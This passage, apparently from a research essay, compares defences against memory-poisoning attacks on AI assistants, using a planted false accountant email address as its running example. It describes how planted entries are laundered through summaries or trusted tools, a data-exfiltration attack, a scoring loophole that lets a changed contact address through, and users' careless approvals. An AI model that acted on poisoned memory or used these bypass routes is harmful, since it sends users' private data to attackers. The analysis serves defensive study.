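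### What the origin rule stopped

Louck compared five classes of defence on eight models from six companies, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's action or a legitimate one. The laundering figures are averages over the three channels.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate action that trusted sources confirm | Legitimate action without confirmation, carried out automatically |
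|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attack but did not protect against laundering. Lineage tracking, which follows the recorded links from an entry back to its sources, caught the planted agreement but could not trace the text once the agent paraphrased it or a trusted tool repeated it. Information-flow control restricts what untrusted data can influence, but the tested version assumed stored memory was clean.

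Louck also tried a stricter lineage rule that blocks an action whenever the trail is unclear. It cut the success rate of laundering by summary from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The rule also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear trail.

The 68% for content scoring applies to a simplified rule. Louck's version allows an action if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree. Louck names SuperLocalMemory as an example of the class, but that system, as Bhardwaj (2026) describes it in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the agents that write to memory. An agent gains trust through consistent writes and loses it through contradictory ones. This wouldn't help in store A, where the same assistant writes every entry.

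TMA-NM's 0% follows largely from its design, because the rule blocks every consequential action whose value comes from an untrusted entry unless there is further confirmation. The tests mainly show that the labels remain intact when real software processes the entries. When Louck tested Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without TMA-NM and in none with it, because the monitor keeps the labels in its own record.

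The first legitimate-use control is weak evidence about store A, because trusted sources confirmed the value in those cases. The second is closer to store A's situation. In that control, TMA-NM passed every unconfirmed legitimate action to the user instead of carrying it out automatically. Its protection in store A therefore depends on the user's answer, which the benchmark did not test. Louck also did not measure how often two independent trusted sources exist in practice.

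Trojan Hippo, another attack that Louck reproduced, resembles the accountant case. It plants an instruction to send data to an attacker's address. The attack succeeded as often with lineage tracking as with no defence (78%), because the address didn't conflict with any trusted record. TMA-NM blocked every attempt because it can treat an address as untrusted without finding a conflict.

### An honest source can be wrong

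An accurate record of origin shows who supplied a statement, but the statement may still be false. If an honest colleague emails the user the accountant's address and leaves out a letter, the assistant can identify the colleague correctly and still save the wrong address. Conversely, the accountant's genuine notice and the attacker's fake one both arrive as untrusted emails.

An entry's origin can still change the odds that it was planted. Suppose again that 1 in 200 uncorroborated entries is planted, and that all the planted entries and a tenth of the honest ones come from outside (the last two figures are also invented). An outside origin then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance that an entry was planted to about 1 in 21. An entry that the user typed himself is much safer, although he may have copied it from a forged letter.

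The ratio falls back to 1 when a false change of address is compared with a genuine one, because both arrive by email. The label therefore marks a group of entries that need more care, but it can't show which of them are false.

All of this requires correct labels. Louck assumes that the software authenticates each channel and that the attacker doesn't control the user's approvals. If an attacker took over a trusted tool, the tool's output would be mislabeled. An attacker who took over the accountant's real mailbox would defeat any check that trusted messages from that address.

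### Ranking entries by origin

Software can also use origin to decide which entries the model reads. Karunanidhi, whose screening tests are described earlier, measured this in the same August 2026 paper. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum whose two main terms are

$$w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(q,m)$ is the similarity between question and entry, and $\tau(m)$ depends on the entry's origin. It is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for those from the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks above a conversation entry only if its similarity is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$.

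Karunanidhi wrote the 360 false exchanges to memory as untrusted and the genuine conversations as trusted, then asked 120 questions:

| Setting | Similarity lead that an untrusted entry needs | Correct answers | Questions for which a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false entries | – | 85.0% | 0% |
| False entries, no weight on origin | 0 | 30.0% | 100% |
| Weight of 0.15, the product's default | 0.175 | 31.7% | 87% |
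| Weight of 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% | 2% |

The false entries resembled the questions closely and had a similarity lead of 0.32, so the default weight had no measurable effect. The higher weight recovered some accuracy, but in that test only the false entries had the untrusted label. Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests with the higher weight.

In the first, about a fifth of the irrelevant genuine exchanges were also labeled untrusted. Accuracy rose from 31.7% without the weighting to 70.0% with it. This increase probably overstates the benefit, because the weighting removed irrelevant genuine text along with the false entries.

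In the second, there were no false entries, but the exchanges that contained the answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the software never fetched any of those exchanges. The assistant usually said it didn't know.

An assistant that reads email could lose many true facts this way, such as flight times, appointments and the accountant's genuine notice. The same weighting might also fail to stop the attack on store A. If the planted entry has a similarity of 0.9 to the request and the unrelated entries have 0.3, it leads by 0.6 and still ranks first. Even if it ranked fifth, the model would still receive it, because the software fetches five entries. Ranking can only place an entry below others, and store A has few other relevant entries.

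Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of fetched entries that can be untrusted instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this. With a limit of one in five, store A's false address would take the one place open to untrusted entries. A genuine notice would also take that place, which is at least better than losing the notice.

Restricting actions, as TMA-NM does, avoids this loss of memory. The assistant can remember the accountant's notice but can't act on the notice alone. But if the user asks for the address and copies it into his own mail program, the monitor has no action to block. Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM doesn't prevent false answers and only shows where they came from.

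### Stricter rules for saving and fetching

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against GhostWriter, combines origin with a language model's judgment of risk. Each of its three rules for saving entries can run with or without a screen on fetched entries, giving six configurations.

| Saving rule | How it decides | Planted entries saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | A model judges whether the entry will be useful later | About 80% with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT, nearly all with Gemini |
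| Middle | A model scores the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and two formulas decide | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at the lowest with GPT, little change with DeepSeek |
| Strict | A model scores seven items, a formula decides, and a second model checks for signs that the first was manipulated | 15% on average with these three models, 77% with Llama |

These results are for the politely worded messages. Undefended agents saved nearly all of them. The strict rule and the retrieval screen together reduced end-to-end attack success to below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

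The middle rule has a gap where the accountant's address is concerned. Let $u$ be the entry's usefulness, $r$ its trustworthiness, $o$ its origin score and $t$ a risk score for its type, each between 0 and 1. The software saves the entry if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-o)<0.6$$

Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for an instruction, so the second expression can never exceed 0.1 for a new address, even from an unknown sender. The first condition is also easy to meet, because the left side is at least 0.6 if the model rates the address as essential, however low it rates the sender's trustworthiness. The rule could therefore let through the changed email address that Torres and colleagues use as their main example.

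The strict rule is more suitable because it tests whether an entry could redirect communications and rejects any that scores badly. But it could reject a genuine new address for the same reason. The retrieval screen has a similar problem because it drops unverifiable claims from untrusted external sources, and neither check provides evidence about which address is correct.

The measured loss of recall was small. On the simulated working week, the retrieval screen or the strict rule lowered the similarity of A-MEM's answers to the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's scores hardly changed. Llama's fell more because it rejected many legitimate entries, and ExpeL also did worse as the rules became stricter.

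The paper's examples of changed facts, a moved meeting room and a rescheduled demonstration, came from inside the company. The strict rule gives internal contacts a source score of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for clients and 0 for untrusted outsiders. The results therefore don't show how many genuine changes from an outside accountant would survive. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew the rules.

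### When a user's approval counts as evidence

Asking the user can give store A a second source only if he knows the address from somewhere else, such as a business card or a phone call. If he searches his inbox and confirms the address from the attacker's email, his answer only repeats the attacker's claim.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some evidence on how people answer such prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve or deny every action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones and 94.1% of the required ones. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and 35% of requests to read bank transactions. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

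Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 versus 18), so fewer prompts did not lead to closer review. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts they saw depended on their rules.

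In the first group, participants were about ten times as likely to refuse an unrequested action as a required one, and 0.43 times as likely to approve it. If these rates applied to store A, a refusal would be strong evidence that the address was false, but an approval would lower the chance that it was false only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 460. The real effect could be weaker, because participants could recognise an unrequested action by comparing it with the task, whereas a false address has no such sign.

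Developers see many more approval prompts. Anthropic calls the tendency to stop paying close attention to them "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the rate alone does not show how many dangerous ones people miss.

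More direct evidence comes from an Anthropic trial in which, according to the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing the testers with its own automatic reviewer, which caught 89%, so it had an interest in the result.

These figures matter for TMA-NM because its benchmark counts a request for confirmation as a successful defence. Suppose agents proposed the attacker's action in 84% of cases, the rate for the undefended direct attack. If users approved 40% of those requests, as in Yan's study, 34% of attacks would succeed. If users missed 86% of the proposed attacks, as the testers did, the success rate would be 73%. These are rough estimates because neither study tested false contact details.

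Better prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. A useful prompt for the tax papers would show the full address and its source, a single email that no other record confirms. It could also ask the user to enter the address himself from another source, which would be harder to do out of habit than pressing a button.

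Software should not treat a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust in an address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or need to keep working.

A fixed rule that the assistant must ask the user about every unconfirmed address is safer than relying on the model to notice when it should ask. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models would save a possible memory, use it only for the current task, verify it or ask the user about it. In all 12 test conditions, models recognised the need to verify more often than the need to ask. However, only three of the differences were statistically significant, and the test had just 70 items.

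### Looking the address up elsewhere

An assistant can use a contacts list or an account record as a second source without relying on the user's attention. In Kwon's access-control test, a correct staff directory prevented every unauthorised grant. But companies maintain staff directories for that purpose, while a private person's contacts list may be incomplete or years out of date.

In store A, the lookup can have four results:

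- The contacts list has no entry for the accountant. The lookup adds no evidence.
- It has the old address, which the user entered years ago. The assistant now has a conflict, as in store B, but cannot tell whether the accountant moved.
- It has the new address, which the user copied from the accountant's business card. This is independent support.
- It has the new address because the mail program added it automatically from the same email. This is another copy.

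The software needs a record of how a contact was created as well as the contact's contents. A phone and a mail account that share one contacts list count as one source.

Louck tested how much such shared sources matter. When an attacker controlled two trusted sources that drew on the same provider, 67% of attacks got past a monitor that only counted sources, while none got past one that recognised the shared provider. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded under either monitor. Requiring three sources reduced this to 0%.

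A company can often meet the two-source requirement, since it may have both a supplier register and a bank's confirmation of the payee. A private user will rarely have two independent records of his accountant's email address, so under TMA-NM most such cases would go to the user for approval.

The accountant is usually the best source. The user can phone him on a number from an old invoice or letter and ask whether he has moved. A number from the email that announced the change isn't safe to use, because an attacker could have put his own number there. The call takes a few minutes and can distinguish a genuine change from a false one, but it fails if the user has no earlier contact details or the accountant doesn't answer.

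### Checking when the tax papers are about to go

The assistant can save an address with a record of where it came from and check it only when it is about to send money or private data. A call for every new contact or a prompt for every entry saved from email would be too much trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests extra confirmation for requests whose consequences are hard to undo.

For the tax papers, the software would first trace the address to the email. It would then look for independent trusted sources and, if there weren't enough, stop and ask the user. The result depends on what he does next:

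| What happens after the assistant stops | Attacker's address | Genuine new address |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves without checking | Papers go to the attacker | Papers go to the accountant |
| The user finds the same email and approves | Papers go to the attacker | Papers go to the accountant |
| The user refuses because he can't be sure | Papers stay private | Papers are delayed |
| The user phones the accountant on an older number | Papers stay private | Papers go to the accountant |

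The check lets the user seek evidence before the harm occurs. It would also catch the attack that spreads a false tax mailbox over two emails, because it depends on where the address came from rather than on a conflict between passages. TMA-NM is weaker if the model assembles an address from fragments in its context, since the monitor may then fail to trace each part to its source.

A designer also has to decide what an approval changes. If the software saves the approved address as a statement from the user, the assistant won't ask again, but one careless approval will make it keep trusting an attacker's address. TMA-NM's single-use approval avoids this but requires asking each time, which may encourage careless answers. A possible compromise is to save the address as confirmed only if the user has checked it with another source, though the software would have to rely on the user's claim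 that he had.

The check can be too lenient with old information. In store B, the user's earlier statement of the address counts as trusted. If the accountant has moved and the model chooses the old address, the assistant sends the papers there without asking the user. It could prevent this by also asking when a newer untrusted entry conflicts with the trusted one, but an attacker could then trigger prompts at will.

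The software must also recognise which actions send private data. Yan built a classifier that uses the descriptions of an agent's tools to sort them by their effects, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The simulated bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A tool for sending email is easy to recognise, but sharing a folder with a new address or inviting that address to a calendar event can reveal the same data.
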